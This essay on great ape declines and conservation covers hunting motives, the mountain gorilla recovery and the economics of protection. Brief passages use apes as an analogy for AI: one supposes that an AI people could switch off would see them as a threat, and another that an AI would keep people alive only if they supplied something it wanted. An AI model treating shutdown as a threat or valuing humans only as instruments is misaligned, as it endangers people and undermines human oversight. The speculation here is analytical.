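| 3.7% (gorillas at best) | Grows | Grows | Grows slowly | Halves in 53 years |

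If Kalimantan had about 42,500 orangutans, as Meijaard and colleagues assumed, people killed between 1.8% and 4.1% of them in the year before the survey. (The paper's rate for females, 0.9–3.6%, is too low because it divides the number of females killed by a population that includes males.) But later surveys suggest that there were many more orangutans at the time. If there were 100,000, the same number of killings would be between 0.8% and 1.8% of the population, which orangutans in the best forest might sustain but those in poorer forest probably could not.

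*The historical range and drivers of decline of the Tapanuli orangutan* describes how Marshall, Lacy and colleagues (2009) modelled the effect of hunting in *Orangutan population biology, life history, and conservation*. They used a population viability analysis, a computer model that simulates births, deaths and bad luck year by year. They started with populations of 250 orangutans, added yearly losses of 1%, 2% or 3% at every age, and ran each case 500 times. In the best habitat, a mix of swamp, riverside and hill forest, a 1% loss shrank the population but didn't wipe it out. In poorer habitat, such as high-altitude forest, a 1% loss led to extinction whatever the starting population. Losses of 2% or more were unsustainable in every habitat.

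In poor forest, a larger starting population only delays the orangutans' disappearance, because *r* there is below 1% and the population keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage. Orangutans from elsewhere don't make up the losses, since females settle close to where they were born.

Even a loss below 1% a year can be too much if hunters keep taking the same number of animals as the population shrinks. CPSG's *Orangutan Population and Habitat Viability Assessment*, the report of a 2016 workshop run by an IUCN planning group, describes this risk in West Leuser, Sumatra. Experts estimated that people removed about 35 of the 5,920 orangutans there each year, or 0.6%, while the forest also shrank slightly. Once only 1,750 orangutans are left, those 35 animals are 2% of the population. In the model, the population typically died out after 235 years, but it could recover if the removals stopped.

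Pig hunters will keep going into the forest as long as there are pigs, even when orangutans are too scarce to support a hunter who lives on them alone. They might catch fewer orangutans by then, but they will still shoot some of the last ones when they come across them. One man told interviewers in Kalimantan that he had met an orangutan "while hunting pigs".

### Roads, guards and city buyers

Much of the demand for meat from the forests of western central Africa now comes from people who live far from any ape. The share of the region's people living in cities rose from about 20% in 1960 to about 60% by the 2010s, according to *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees* (Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues, 2018). Many city dwellers like the taste of bushmeat (the meat of wild animals), associate it with their culture and will pay extra for it.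 Roads let hunters reach the forest and send meat back to these buyers, so a hunter can kill many more animals than his own village could eat.

Strindberg and colleagues combined nest counts made between 2003 and 2013 at 59 sites in five countries. The fieldwork took 61,000 person-days, and researchers walked more than 8,700 kilometres, according to iDiv (2018). The team modelled how ape density varied with forest height, roads, human population, past Ebola outbreaks, the presence of guards and whether local people ate apes. They estimated that there were 361,900 western lowland gorillas and 128,700 central chimpanzees in 2013. These estimates were well above earlier figures, mainly because the model also covered forest that nobody had surveyed.

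Gorilla numbers fell by 19.4% between 2005 and 2013, or about 2.7% a year. At that rate the population halves in about 25 years. If the population would have grown by 3% a year without hunting, disease and other pressures, then those pressures were killing about 5.7% of the gorillas each year, or more than 20,000 animals.

The team found no significant change in chimpanzee numbers. Gorillas are easier to kill than chimpanzees because they live in stable groups of about ten, spend more time on the ground and leave clear trails. The adult male also tends to confront a hunter, whereas chimpanzees scatter quietly. If the hunter shoots the male, the group may break up and unrelated males may then kill its infants, so one shooting can lead to the deaths of several gorillas.

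The presence of guards predicted gorilla density better than anything else in the model. Compared with a guarded site half a kilometre from a road, predicted density was 48% as high at an unguarded site 25 kilometres from a road and 31% as high at an unguarded site half a kilometre from one. This doesn't prove that guards saved the gorillas, since governments and companies may post guards where there are already many apes. But density fell closer to roads only at unguarded sites, while at guarded sites it rose, probably because gorillas eat the herbs that grow in roadside clearings. This suggests that the roads did harm mainly by bringing hunters.

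About 77% of the gorillas and 81% of the chimpanzees lived outside protected areas. Some of these apes lived in logging concessions with guards, but 59% of gorillas and 66% of chimpanzees lived in areas without guards.

Whether people are willing to eat apes also matters, especially for chimpanzees. Along part of the coast of Gabon and Congo, where local custom forbids eating chimpanzees, they live wherever forest remains, even though companies have logged most of it several times. With other conditions similar, the model predicted 88% more chimpanzee nests there than in an area of Congo where people did eat chimpanzees.

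### Grauer's gorillas in war

War brought people who needed meat into the forest itself. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, hundreds of thousands of refugees fled into eastern Congo, where a civil war broke out in 1996 and lasted until 2003. Armed groups seized small mines deep in the forest, and the miners and fighters there hunted for food. According to *Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate*, they targeted larger animals because these provide more meat. Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues (2021) point out in *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* that a gorilla is also good value for a hunter who has to pay for ammunition, because one cartridge yields far more meat than it would from a monkey or a small antelope.

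The number of gorillas in the highland part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park fell by about half, from about 258 to 130, according to Mongabay's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, biggest factor in decline of Grauer's gorillas* (2024). The study it describes found that war explained the decline, and that the presence or absence of Indigenous communities did not. Numbers rose again once the fighting ended and rangers could resume their patrols. More than 150 rangers died because of the insecurity in eastern Congo in the two decades before 2016.

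The same insecurity made the 2016 estimate of 3,800 gorillas very uncertain. The researchers had planned to survey 120 randomly chosen five-kilometre squares of forest but could reach only 40. They added records from rangers and local people, modelled where gorillas probably still lived, and multiplied that area, 19,700 square kilometres, by an average density of 0.193 gorillas per square kilometre. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1,280 to 9,050. Plumptre and colleagues used a higher density from new surveys to reach the corrected figure of 6,800, which is well within that range.

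The evidence that hunting caused the decline still holds after the correction. In Kahuzi-Biega as a whole, gorilla numbers fell by about 85% between the mid-1990s and the 2010s, while chimpanzee numbers stayed roughly stable. Forest clearing would have harmed both species. Surveyors can confuse the two species' old nests, but probably not often enough to explain such a large difference. In the lowlands, gorilla density also increased with distance from mines, up to about seven kilometres, and from roads, up to about ten.

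### What the killers wanted

Davis and colleagues went back to the Kalimantan interviews to find out why people had killed orangutans. They kept the 143 reliable respondents who admitted killing at least one and gave a clear reason, and who had killed 328 in total. The last column of the table sorts the reasons by the four motives introduced earlier: side effect, use, retaliation and hostility.

| Reason given | Orangutans killed | People who gave it | Motive |
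|---|---|---|---|
| To eat | 146 | 80 | Use |
| Other trade in animals or meat | 66 | 3 | Use |
| Fear or self-defence | 29 | 22 | Closest to retaliation |
| Crop raiding | 25 | 12 | Retaliation |
| Traditional medicine | 24 | 5 | Use |
| By accident or chance while hunting other animals | 14 | 7 | Mostly side effect |
| Sport | 9 | 4 | Use |
| To take an infant | 6 | 5 | Use |
| Paid or forced to kill | 6 | 2 | Unclear |
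| Interrupting logging | 3 | 3 | Retaliation |

Use accounts for 251 of the 328 deaths (77%), retaliation for 17% if it includes fear, and side effects for 4%. These totals exclude the respondent who reported killing 100 orangutans, all for medicine. Nobody said they wanted to be rid of orangutans altogether.

The share of orangutans killed for use is probably too high, because three traders killed 66 of the animals. When Davis and colleagues scaled the answers up to all of Kalimantan, adjusting for each province's population, conflict (fear, crop raiding, pay and logging) accounted for 38% or 46% of deaths, depending on which of the paper's two sets of totals is used. Many people also avoided the question. In the original analysis by Meijaard and colleagues, the reason was unknown for 41% of those who had killed an orangutan, and only 14% said it was for food.

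The locations of the killings support the view that hunting was separate from disputes over crops. Orangutans raided crops mostly in the lowlands, but villagers were more likely to have killed one if they lived in the forested uplands or went into the forest to hunt, log or mine. Still, among people who had seen orangutans near their village, 23% of those who reported crop raiding had killed one, compared with 7% of the others. But when an orangutan came into a garden, nearly half of the villagers tried to chase it off, and only 5% killed it or tried to.

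The interviews cover deliberate killing much better than deaths from lost habitat or disease, where the harm is usually a side effect. Even at 3,100 killings a year, the top of the survey's range, people in Kalimantan would have killed about 50,000 orangutans in 16 years, a third of the 148,500 that Voigt and colleagues estimated Borneo had lost. Unreported killings and deaths in Malaysian Borneo would explain part of the difference, and the model may have overestimated the loss. The rest would be mostly side effects, such as deaths after companies cleared the forest. Nobody has made a similar tally for all the great apes.

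A hunter who tracks a gorilla for its meat kills it on purpose, so the common claim that apes are victims of indifference rather than malice is only partly right. But he doesn't want to end the species, and he would lose a source of food or income if it disappeared. The motive closest to hostility is that of a farmer or company that wants every ape off a particular piece of land. That can wipe out a local population, but the aim is much narrower than that of a government campaign to rid a whole region of wolves.

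An AI with no use for human bodies would lack the motive behind most of the killings in the table, so hunting is a weaker precedent for AI than forest clearing. Fear may be more relevant than its small share of the deaths suggests. Twenty-two people killed an orangutan because they felt threatened by it, although it could at most have injured them. An AI that people could switch off would face a much greater threat.

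## How mountain gorillas recovered

Mountain gorillas are the only great apes known to be increasing in number, and the wild apes that people look after most closely. About 250 lived in the Virunga volcanoes in 1981. By 2016, survey teams had found 604 there (Hickey, Granjon and colleagues, *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys*, 2019). Another survey counted 459 in and around Bwindi, the only other forest where mountain gorillas live (Hickey, Uzabaho and colleagues, *Bwindi-Sarambwe 2018 Surveys*, 2019). Uganda's wildlife authority announced the official combined total of 1,063 in December 2019 (UC Davis, *Mountain Gorilla Census Results Announced*, 2019).

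The mountain gorilla population of the Virungas and Bwindi combined reached a low of just under 620 in the 1980s, according to *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026), a statement from Senckenberg, the German research institute that led the assessment. If we date that low to 1985, growth to the total of 1,063 has averaged about 1.6% a year. allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) overstates the recovery by comparing that total with about 300 gorillas in 1990, an old figure for the Virungas alone. The Virungas already had 320 gorillas in 1989, and that count excludes Bwindi.

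### How fast the population grew

The Virungas have the longer record. Each growth rate in the table follows from the counts in its row and the row above, except the last, which corrects for a change in method.

| Census | Virunga gorillas | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | Just under −1% |
| 1989 | 320 | +2.9% |
| 2003 | 380 | +1.2% |
| 2010 | 480, including an allowance for missed animals | +3.4% |
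| 2015–16 | 604 found, 639–669 estimated | About +3% |

The population grew from 254 to 604 in 35 years, or 2.5% a year ((604/254)^(1/35) − 1), a rate that doubles a population in about 28 years. Growth was slow between 1989 and 2003, a period that included the Rwandan genocide and the Congolese civil war, when soldiers and refugees occupied parts of the parks.

The last row would be too high without the correction. Teams found 458 gorillas in 2010 and 604 in 2016, which looks like growth of 4.7% a year, but they searched the forest once for the first count and twice for the second. *Estimating abundance and growth rates in a wild mountain gorilla population* (Granjon, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) uses the overlap between the two later searches to estimate how many gorillas each missed. Among gorillas that nobody monitors daily, the teams found 130 in the first search and 134 in the second,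 including 78 they had found in the first. The first search had therefore detected 78 of the 134, or 58%. If it detected the same share of all unmonitored gorillas, there were about 223 of them (130 × 134 ÷ 78). The paper's more careful models gave estimates of 221 and 251. Applying the same detection rates to the 2010 count lowered the estimated growth to about 3% a year.

The rise in Bwindi is less certain. The teams found only 14 of the 33 unmonitored groups in both sweeps, so they must have missed others. The survey report treats growth as confirmed because even the minimum count of 459 exceeds the 2011 estimate of 400. The geneticist Katerina Guschanski disagrees in *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*. She points out that the 2011 teams made only one systematic sweep and probably overlooked whole groups, so the extra gorillas may already have been there in 2011.

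A newer census exists, but its total was not yet available in early October 2026. A Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that preliminary data showed growth and that researchers were still analysing their samples, but gave no figure. An allAfrica report the next day described officials announcing 1,063 as a new total, though the figure was not new. The next count in the Virungas is overdue because the pandemic and fighting disrupted the usual interval of five to seven years, according to Berggorilla & Regenwald Direkthilfe's *Gorilla Journal* (2025).

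### Guards, vets and visitors

Around 2010, the Virungas had more than 50 field staff for every 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. The gorillas' forest covers 450 square kilometres, so at least 225 people were looking after about 400 gorillas, more than one for every two animals. Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011) give these figures in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* and divide the work into two kinds. "Conventional" conservation tries to reduce the harm people do, through patrols, law enforcement and projects for nearby villages. "Extreme" conservation adds deliberate help for individual animals.

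Patrols cover the whole forest and remove more than 1,500 snares a year. The 2015–16 census teams destroyed another 384 snares and found a dead gorilla in one of them. They saw no sign that illegal activity had declined since 2010.

Only habituated groups get the extra help. A separate team stays with each group during daylight, which deters poachers and lets the team notice when a gorilla is limping or coughing. Vets usually treat a gorilla only when they think its life is at risk. Between 1967 and 2008 they treated 42 habituated gorillas for snare wounds, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other problems, or about one treatment a year for every 50 gorillas. Of these, 41 of the snared gorillas and 36 of those with respiratory disease survived.

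Habituation also makes tourism possible. Nearly 20,000 people visited gorillas in Rwanda in 2008 and brought the park service about $8 million, or some $400 each. Tourism pays much of the staff costs, and charities pay much of the rest, especially during wars, when visitors stay away. In Uganda, villages near the parks receive a share of the revenue for local projects, which officials say makes people less likely to see gorillas as a threat. But at a gorilla festival in 2026, the mayor of Ruhija, a town beside Bwindi, asked the wildlife authority to do more for residents, and a government representative complained that some conservation partners were using their positions to help visitors break the rules on gorilla tracking.

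Tourism makes use of gorillas, as hunting does, but tourists will pay only to see live ones. This protects the gorillas more reliably than goodwill would as long as tourists keep coming, but less reliably if they stop. An AI would have a similar reason to keep people alive only if living people could supply something it wanted and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

### Did the extra help cause the growth?

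Robbins and colleagues compared gorillas habituated to people with unhabituated ones in the same forest over four decades. Habituated groups grew from 30 gorillas to 339, but part of that increase came from habituating 122 more animals. After adjusting for this and for gorillas that moved between the two kinds of group, they found that habituated gorillas had increased by 4.1% a year and unhabituated ones had declined by 0.7%. At those rates, the habituated population would double in 17 years and the unhabituated one would halve in about a century. The habituated gorillas did better in every interval between censuses.

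The 4.1% growth rate is above the 3.7% that Ryan and Walsh gave as the maximum for a gorilla population, partly because of the mix of ages in these groups. Robbins and colleagues calculate that growth would be 3.1% if birth and death rates stayed the same for several generations and the mix of ages stopped changing.

The team estimated the vets' contribution by recalculating growth as if every treated gorilla had died. The growth rate fell from 4.1% to 2.2%, a drop of 1.9 percentage points, or 40% of the total gap of 4.8 points. This is a maximum, because some animals would have recovered without treatment. If half of the treated animals had, the vets' share would be closer to a fifth. The team attributes most of the remaining gap to better protection from poachers, but it inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not measure the effect directly.

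Chance was the easiest explanation to rule out. In 1,000 simulations of the habituated population, random variation in births and deaths gave the growth rate a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, a twelfth of the gap. Food didn't seem to matter either. Some groups' ranges held 15 times as much food per square metre as others, yet females in the richer ranges did not start breeding earlier, give birth more often or lose fewer infants.

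But the food test used only habituated groups, and nobody chose at random which gorillas to habituate. Growth has varied across the Virungas, and *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif mountain gorilla population* suggests that vegetation may explain some of the variation. Politics may explain more of it. In Granjon and colleagues' list of groups for 2016, 11 of the 13 unmonitored groups lived in Congo, compared with eight of the 28 monitored ones (three others ranged on both sides of the border with Rwanda). Unmonitored gorillas were therefore more likely to live in Congo, the country with the most armed groups, and living there could explain some of the gap.

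The newer figures also weaken the contrast between monitored and unmonitored gorillas. Between 2010 and 2016, monitored gorillas increased by 4.4% a year, while the estimate for unmonitored ones was 0.5% in one model and 1.1% in the other, with margins of error that included both decline and growth. Many of the unmonitored gorillas had come from monitored groups. Thirty-nine animals moved to unmonitored groups and only two moved the other way, so migration added a net 37 animals to an unmonitored population that grew by only 44 in the first model.

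Intensive care probably caused much of the recovery, though the exact share is unclear. No rival explanation accounts for a gap this large and persistent, and dozens of animals survived injuries and infections that could have killed them. The groups under the closest supervision grew fastest, which is also fairly good evidence that apes can do well without much autonomy. But the gorillas still choose their mates and companions and move around the forest as they like, while people decide where the forest ends and which sick animals to treat.

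### What would happen if people stopped

In August 2026 the IUCN released its first Green Status assessment of eastern gorillas. Unlike the Red List, the Green Status measures how close a species is to full recovery. A species scores 100% if it has viable populations and plays its normal part in the ecosystem throughout its original range.

Jessi Junker led the assessment, and more than 60 experts contributed to or reviewed it. The assessors reconstructed where eastern gorillas lived around the turn of the 19th century and divided the area into five units, four for Grauer's gorillas and one for mountain gorillas. For each unit, they judged the population's current state, the state it would be in if nobody had ever protected it, and its future state if protection continued or stopped. The species' conservation dependence is the drop from its present score to the score expected without further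 protection.

Mountain gorillas scored 25%, which the IUCN classes as Largely Depleted. Grauer's gorillas scored 15%, or Critically Depleted. A population can therefore more than double and still be far from recovered. Senckenberg gives no figures for how much the gorillas depend on protection, but says that without it Grauer's gorillas would probably decline rapidly and mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains.

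These are expert judgements about something nobody has tried. Many of the experts work in gorilla conservation, so they may be inclined to think it indispensable, though they also know the forests best. The comparison by Robbins and colleagues gives a rough check on part of the claim. If the daily guards and vets left but the patrols continued, the habituated gorillas' growth rate might fall towards the −0.7% of the unhabituated ones, a slow decline. Losing the patrols as well would leave more than 1,500 extra snares in the forest every year.

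The genocide in Rwanda and its aftermath reduced conservation work between 1994 and 1998, providing a partial test of how gorillas do with less care. Those in the main research area kept increasing by more than 3.5% a year, though some monitoring continued through most of the fighting. Robbins and colleagues add that local people did not traditionally eat gorillas, and that every side in the conflict knew what tourism was worth. A population that nobody is trying to kill can evidently survive a few years of reduced care, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if care ended permanently.

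### Crowded groups and dead infants

Population growth has begun to cause deaths among the gorillas. In *Violent encounters between social units*, Caillaud, Eckardt and colleagues (2020) studied 50 years of records from the area around Karisoke, the research centre Dian Fossey founded in Rwanda in 1967. By 2006 the gorillas there lived in three unusually large groups, one with 65 members. Then old leaders died or faced challenges from younger males, the groups split, and within a few years there were three times as many groups.

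The new groups had little space to move into, because farms, volcanoes and other gorillas surrounded them. The overlap between their ranges grew elevenfold, and meetings between groups more than tripled. When groups fight, males often kill the other side's infants. The yearly risk of an infant dying this way rose from 2% before 2007 to 9% afterwards. Seven adult males also died from wounds after such encounters, compared with one before 2007.

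Annual growth in this part of the population fell from 5.05% in 2000 to 2.37% in 2017, a drop of 2.68 points. Infants made up 22% of the gorillas, so the extra killings lowered growth by (0.09 − 0.02) × 22%, or 1.54 points, which is 57% of the drop. That percentage is uncertain because it is based on 25 killings, and growth in 2017 could have been anywhere from 0.4% to 4.4%. The Karisoke gorillas were also at most a quarter of those in the Virungas.

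The cause seems to have been the number of groups in the area, since the number of gorillas per square kilometre fell by 30% as some groups shifted south. Food shortage is an unlikely explanation because the interval between births did not lengthen significantly. Later research, summarised in the *Gorilla Journal*, found that frequent meetings between groups have another harmful effect, because they give females more chances to change groups. A female who moves once between births waits seven and a half months longer for her next infant.

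In the 1990s the biologist Alastair McNeilage estimated that the Virungas could support about 600 gorillas. More than that live there now and show no sign of hunger, so the limit may be higher, but the forest can't expand on its own. Up to 820 people live on each square kilometre around it. Robin Morrison, who led the research on females, warned in Mongabay's *Mountain gorilla reproduction slows with female transfers, study shows* (2022) that slower breeding and more deaths could become the norm without more habitat. Rwanda plans to restore parts of its park that became farmland between the 1950s and the 1970s. This would help the gorillas but means giving up fields in some of the most crowded countryside in Africa.

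### Who pays for protection

People have died and lost homes because of gorilla conservation. In 2018 suspected militia members ambushed and killed five rangers and their driver in Virunga National Park, the Congolese park that contains part of the gorillas' forest. It was reportedly the deadliest attack in the park's history up to then (Mongabay, *East Africa's mountain gorilla population now numbers more than 1,000*, 2018).

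The Batwa, an Indigenous people who lived by hunting and gathering, lost their forests. Uganda evicted them from Bwindi when it made the forest a national park in 1991. The consequences are best documented in Kahuzi-Biega, a park for Grauer's gorillas in Congo, where the state had also expelled the Batwa. The *Gorilla Journal* summarises a study by Fergus Simpson and colleagues, who combined satellite images with interviews over five years. After the authorities repeatedly broke promises of land elsewhere, groups of Batwa moved back into the park in October 2018. Between 2019 and 2022, the two areas they returned to lost 2,138 hectares of tree cover, while a comparison area lost 22 hectares.

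Batwa chiefs had been selling access to the forest to charcoal and timber traders, and armed Batwa killed a park guard in 2019. But the Batwa had only a small part in a trade that also enriched businessmen, soldiers and rebels, and they had few other ways to make a living. Park guards and soldiers committed human rights abuses when they tried to remove the Batwa. Simpson and colleagues conclude that both the Batwa and the guards were victims as well as perpetrators. The treatment of the Batwa is a practical problem for gorilla conservation as well as a moral one, because people who lose their land to a park have little reason to defend it.

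### Guards elsewhere in Africa

Other evidence suggests that protection also works outside the Virungas. In *Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk*, Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues (2011) collected records for 109 parks, reserves and managed forests that had apes at the outset, across 16 countries. For each area, they recorded the share of years between 1990 and 2009 with guards, support from a conservation charity, tourism or a research station. They tested how well each factor predicted whether apes were still there, allowing for national income, war, damaged habitat and the number of people nearby.

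Apes were more likely to survive where guards, charities, tourism or research had been present for longer. Guards and charities predicted survival about equally well, and both were clearly better predictors than tourism or research. This fits the Virungas, where tourism helps mainly by paying for guards.

The four kinds of effort tended to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The survival of apes may also explain the effort, since a charity has less reason to stay in a forest once its apes are gone. The study counted an area as a success if any apes remained, so a park that had lost nine-tenths of its chimpanzees counted the same as one that had lost none. The study is good evidence that apes tend to disappear from neglected areas, but much weaker evidence about what makes a population grow.

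Some populations of Grauer's gorillas have remained stable with far less supervision than the Virunga groups receive, including those in the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area, two forests that local communities manage. *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla* (Solarz, 2026) reports that conservationists see more community-managed forests as a realistic way to help the subspecies. In August 2025, the government of North Kivu province granted communities four more forests, which form a corridor between two protected areas. Residents had discussed the plan village by village for 18 months.

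These forests suggest that apes can survive without constant medical care. But the new corridor is still intact partly because it is remote. Its main village is a seven-day walk from the headquarters of the charity that supports it. If remoteness has also protected the gorillas in the other community forests, a road could undo what the villagers have achieved.

### Why the recovery is hard to copy

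Mountain gorillas were unusually easy to help. Robbins and colleagues note that intensive care is most practical for small populations of ground-living animals that have small ranges and are easy to find. Orangutans live high in the trees and mostly alone, so guarding them as closely would take roughly one team per animal. Local tradition also helped, because hunters in the Virungas did not want gorillas for meat, unlike hunters in much of the Congo basin.

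The gorillas' appeal to people also helped. Tourists will pay hundreds of dollars to sit near a gorilla family, and charities could raise money for gorillas even when war kept tourists away. Researchers have also worked in the Virungas since 1967, long enough for the benefit to show in an ape that breeds slowly. A donor who expected results within five years might have given up in the 1970s, when the population was still falling.

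The largest obstacle to protecting western lowland gorillas in the same way may be their number. The roughly 316,000 gorillas would need more than 170,000 staff at the Virunga ratio, and most of the gorillas live in forests that few tourists will ever reach.

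## Why protection falls short although it costs little

Governments, charities and companies spent about $67 million a year on orangutan conservation between 2015 and 2019, less than a millionth of world output, and orangutan numbers kept falling. That figure covers direct spending, such as rangers' wages, but not the much larger income that people give up when they keep a forest standing, or the burden on people who live beside apes.

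### Three kinds of cost

The spending figure of $67 million comes from *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (Santika, Sherman and colleagues, 2022). We can estimate the size of the world economy from *Economic costs of global forest protection may be overstated* (Nepal, Waldron and colleagues, 2026), which equates $115 billion with 0.1% of global output. That implies a total of about $115 trillion, of which $67 million is 0.58 parts per million. The world economy was smaller in the late 2010s, perhaps $80 trillion, but the share was still only about 0.8 parts per million. The spending works out at roughly $600–1,000 a year for each orangutan.

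Forgone income is what the owner or leaseholder of a forest could have earned by clearing it. *The Financial and Political Opportunity Costs of Orangutan Conservation* (Swarna Nantha, 2014) puts the pre-tax profit from oil palm at $567–923 per hectare a year, averaging $745. By the paper's standard, a healthy population of Bornean orangutans needs at least 500 to 1,000 square kilometres, so protecting one population could mean giving up $37–75 million a year. Palm oil companies could therefore earn as much from one population's forest as everyone together spent on orangutans. This is a high estimate because it assumes that oil palm would grow profitably on every hectare.

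Around 2012, about 47,000 square kilometres of the Bornean orangutan's range was leased to oil palm companies or open to future leasing for plantations. At $745 per hectare, the forgone profit on all of it would be $3.5 billion a year, more than 50 times the direct spending. That is still only about 30 parts per million of world output. But when deciding what to do with a forest, a company compares the profit with its other investments, and a district government compares the revenue with its budget.

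*Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity* cites an estimate that, worldwide, running a protected area costs about 14% of the farm income people give up for it. The gap is far wider in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, where conservationists spent $85 a year per square kilometre of orangutan habitat, while oil palm could have earned nearly $75,000.

Nepal and colleagues argue that adding up forgone income hectare by hectare exaggerates the cost of protecting forests on a large scale. If many countries stop logging at once, timber becomes scarcer and its price rises, so the remaining producers earn more. In their model, protecting 30% of the world's land cuts timber production by 0.7–1.8% but raises prices by 4.5–9.6%, and the forestry industry's income after costs rises.

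This is a good argument about global policy, but it doesn't help much with a particular ape forest. The model covers timber but not palm oil, and producers gain because customers pay more. A company deciding about one concession can't move the world price, so it would lose income by protecting the forest. Some countries with great apes would also lose heavily. In the scenario that puts wildlife first, forestry income falls by 36% in Malaysia and 57% in Rwanda.

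The third cost falls on people near the forest, who may lose farmland, crops or the right to hunt. *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?* estimates that a ban on clearing forest for shifting agriculture cost the median household in its study area in Madagascar $2,375. This is a net present value, the sum of all future losses with later ones counted for less. At a discount rate of 5%, it equals a permanent loss of about $120 a year, which is a lot for a poor farming family. Madagascar has no apes, so the figure is only a rough guide to losses around ape reserves. It also doesn't measure losses like that of the Batwa, who were living in the forests that became gorilla parks.

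### What a billion dollars did for orangutans

Santika and colleagues tried to work out what orangutan conservation had achieved from 2000 to 2019. They gathered data on 259 investments in Kalimantan, Sumatra and the Malaysian state of Sabah, and estimated missing budgets from those of similar organisations. The investments totalled $870 million, or $1.16 billion after adjusting for inflation.

They then divided the land into five-kilometre squares and modelled whether orangutans were present in each during four five-year periods. The model used 15 variables, including forest cover, rainfall and the distance to the nearest patrols, rescue centre or other conservation project. To estimate what would have happened without patrols, for instance, they multiplied the distance to the nearest patrol by 100 and ran the model again. For protected areas, they also assumed people would have cleared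 the forest faster without protection. They took the difference between the two runs as the benefit and divided it by the cost.

| Region | Yearly spending per km² of habitat | Orangutans per 25 km², 2000–04 to 2015–19 | Activity with the best return | Yearly cost per extra orangutan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimantan | $85 | 17.4 to 13.8 (−21%) | Habitat protection | About $1,400 |
| Sabah | $676 | 13.9 to 11.4 (−18%) | Public outreach, with habitat protection close behind | About $4,500 |
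| Sumatra | $272 | 10.3 to 8.7 (−16%) | Patrols | About $4,300 |

The last column follows from the paper's estimates of how many more orangutans each square would hold for every $10,000 spent there per year. Kalimantan had the lowest spending, the steepest decline and the lowest cost of keeping an orangutan alive, so moving money there would probably have saved more orangutans. But $10,000 a year per square is nearly five times what conservationists spent in Kalimantan, and the return might shrink as they moved on to harder places.

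Erik Meijaard, who co-wrote the paper, said in Mongabay's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save?* (2022) that about 100,000 orangutans disappeared despite the spending, and that without it the loss would probably have been 135,000. If so, the money prevented about a quarter of the losses, at a cost of some $33,000 per orangutan saved. The population still fell because people kept clearing forest and hunting in most of the range, where there was little money to stop them. Annual spending rose from $26 million in the early 2000s to $67 million, but after inflation it grew only 1.3 times.

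These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without conservation, which nobody can observe. An outside economist told Mongabay that a place with strong institutions may attract more money and also lose fewer orangutans for other reasons, which would make the money look more effective than it was. The paper also reports that protected areas in Sumatra reduced forest loss by a quarter, which implies that people would have cleared forest 1.33 times as fast without them. The model assumes four times as fast, so unless the wording is a slip, it overstates what protected areas achieved there. The finding that habitat protection and patrols do more good than most alternatives is more reliable than any of the exact figures.

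### Who decides about the land

Most people who give money to save orangutans have no say over the forests where orangutans live. Nearly all of Borneo's forest is public land, and governments decide whether to lease it. Local governments in Indonesia earned an average of about $10 per hectare a year in land tax from plantations, according to Swarna Nantha. Kalimantan had 13,593 square kilometres of orangutan forest that was open to conversion but not yet leased. Replacing the land tax on all of it would have cost about $14 million a year, a fifth of what people were spending on orangutans.

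Swarna Nantha explains why this apparent bargain may not work. Some palm oil companies pay kickbacks or make political donations to the officials who allocate land, and a payment to the district treasury doesn't replace money that an official would have received personally. Districts also compete for investors, so a company that one district turns away may clear forest in another. The central government also has a reason to favour plantations, because its export tax brought in about $260 per hectare each year. And if a charity leases a forest to protect it, the government can give the land to a plantation company when the lease runs out.

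Governments can protect land cheaply when they want to. In 2007, *The Costs of Exclusion* reported that about 60% of Sabah's orangutans lived outside protected areas, in forests that local communities and industries also used. Sabah's government then expanded its protected areas from 12% to nearly 30% of the state, and by 2020 more than 70% of the orangutans lived inside them. The government already controlled the land, so it had little to buy, and most of the direct cost came later from patrols.

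Elsewhere, the people who would gain from clearing a forest are usually much better organised than those who want to keep it. Compensating companies and landowners for the full $3.5 billion of forgone profit would cost each person alive about 43 cents a year. Hardly anyone will lobby a foreign government over 43 cents, but a company that hopes to plant 10,000 hectares stands to make over $7 million a year and can afford to keep lobbying.

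### Aid cuts and war

Apes need protection for decades, but most conservation money comes in grants that last a few years and can end sooner. Until 2025 the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was one of the world's largest funders of conservation. It spent about $366 million on biodiversity in the 2024 fiscal year, just over a dollar per American (Mukpo, 2026, *New report reveals the environmental cost of USAID’s destruction*). In early 2025 the Trump administration ended around 5,200 of the agency's contracts, and in July it closed the agency.

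In Liberia, USAID had been the main funder of up to 80 local guards who patrolled forests where western chimpanzees live. According to bioGraphic's *The Future of Conservation Without U.S. Aid*, when the charity that employed the guards said it could no longer pay them, one replied that they would have to go back to what they used to do, which in her case was illegal hunting. The patrols restarted in August 2025 with short-term money from another charity. In Tanzania, USAID withdrew from a five-year chimpanzee project less than two years after promising it $29.5 million, according to John (2025), *Jane Goodall chimpanzee conservation project in Tanzania hit by USAID cuts*.

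A group that patrols Sumatra's Leuser forests, where orangutans live, had to reduce its patrol teams, most of which the US Fish and Wildlife Service had paid for, according to *USAID funding freeze throws international conservation into disarray* (Mongabay, 2025). The group has kept some patrols going with money it had set aside for a field station. The British government has also cut its main forest programme in the Congo basin from £90 million to £18.8 million, of which it had already spent £15 million, according to *UK withdraws millions in funding from world’s second-largest rainforest in Congo* (Gabbatiss, 2026).

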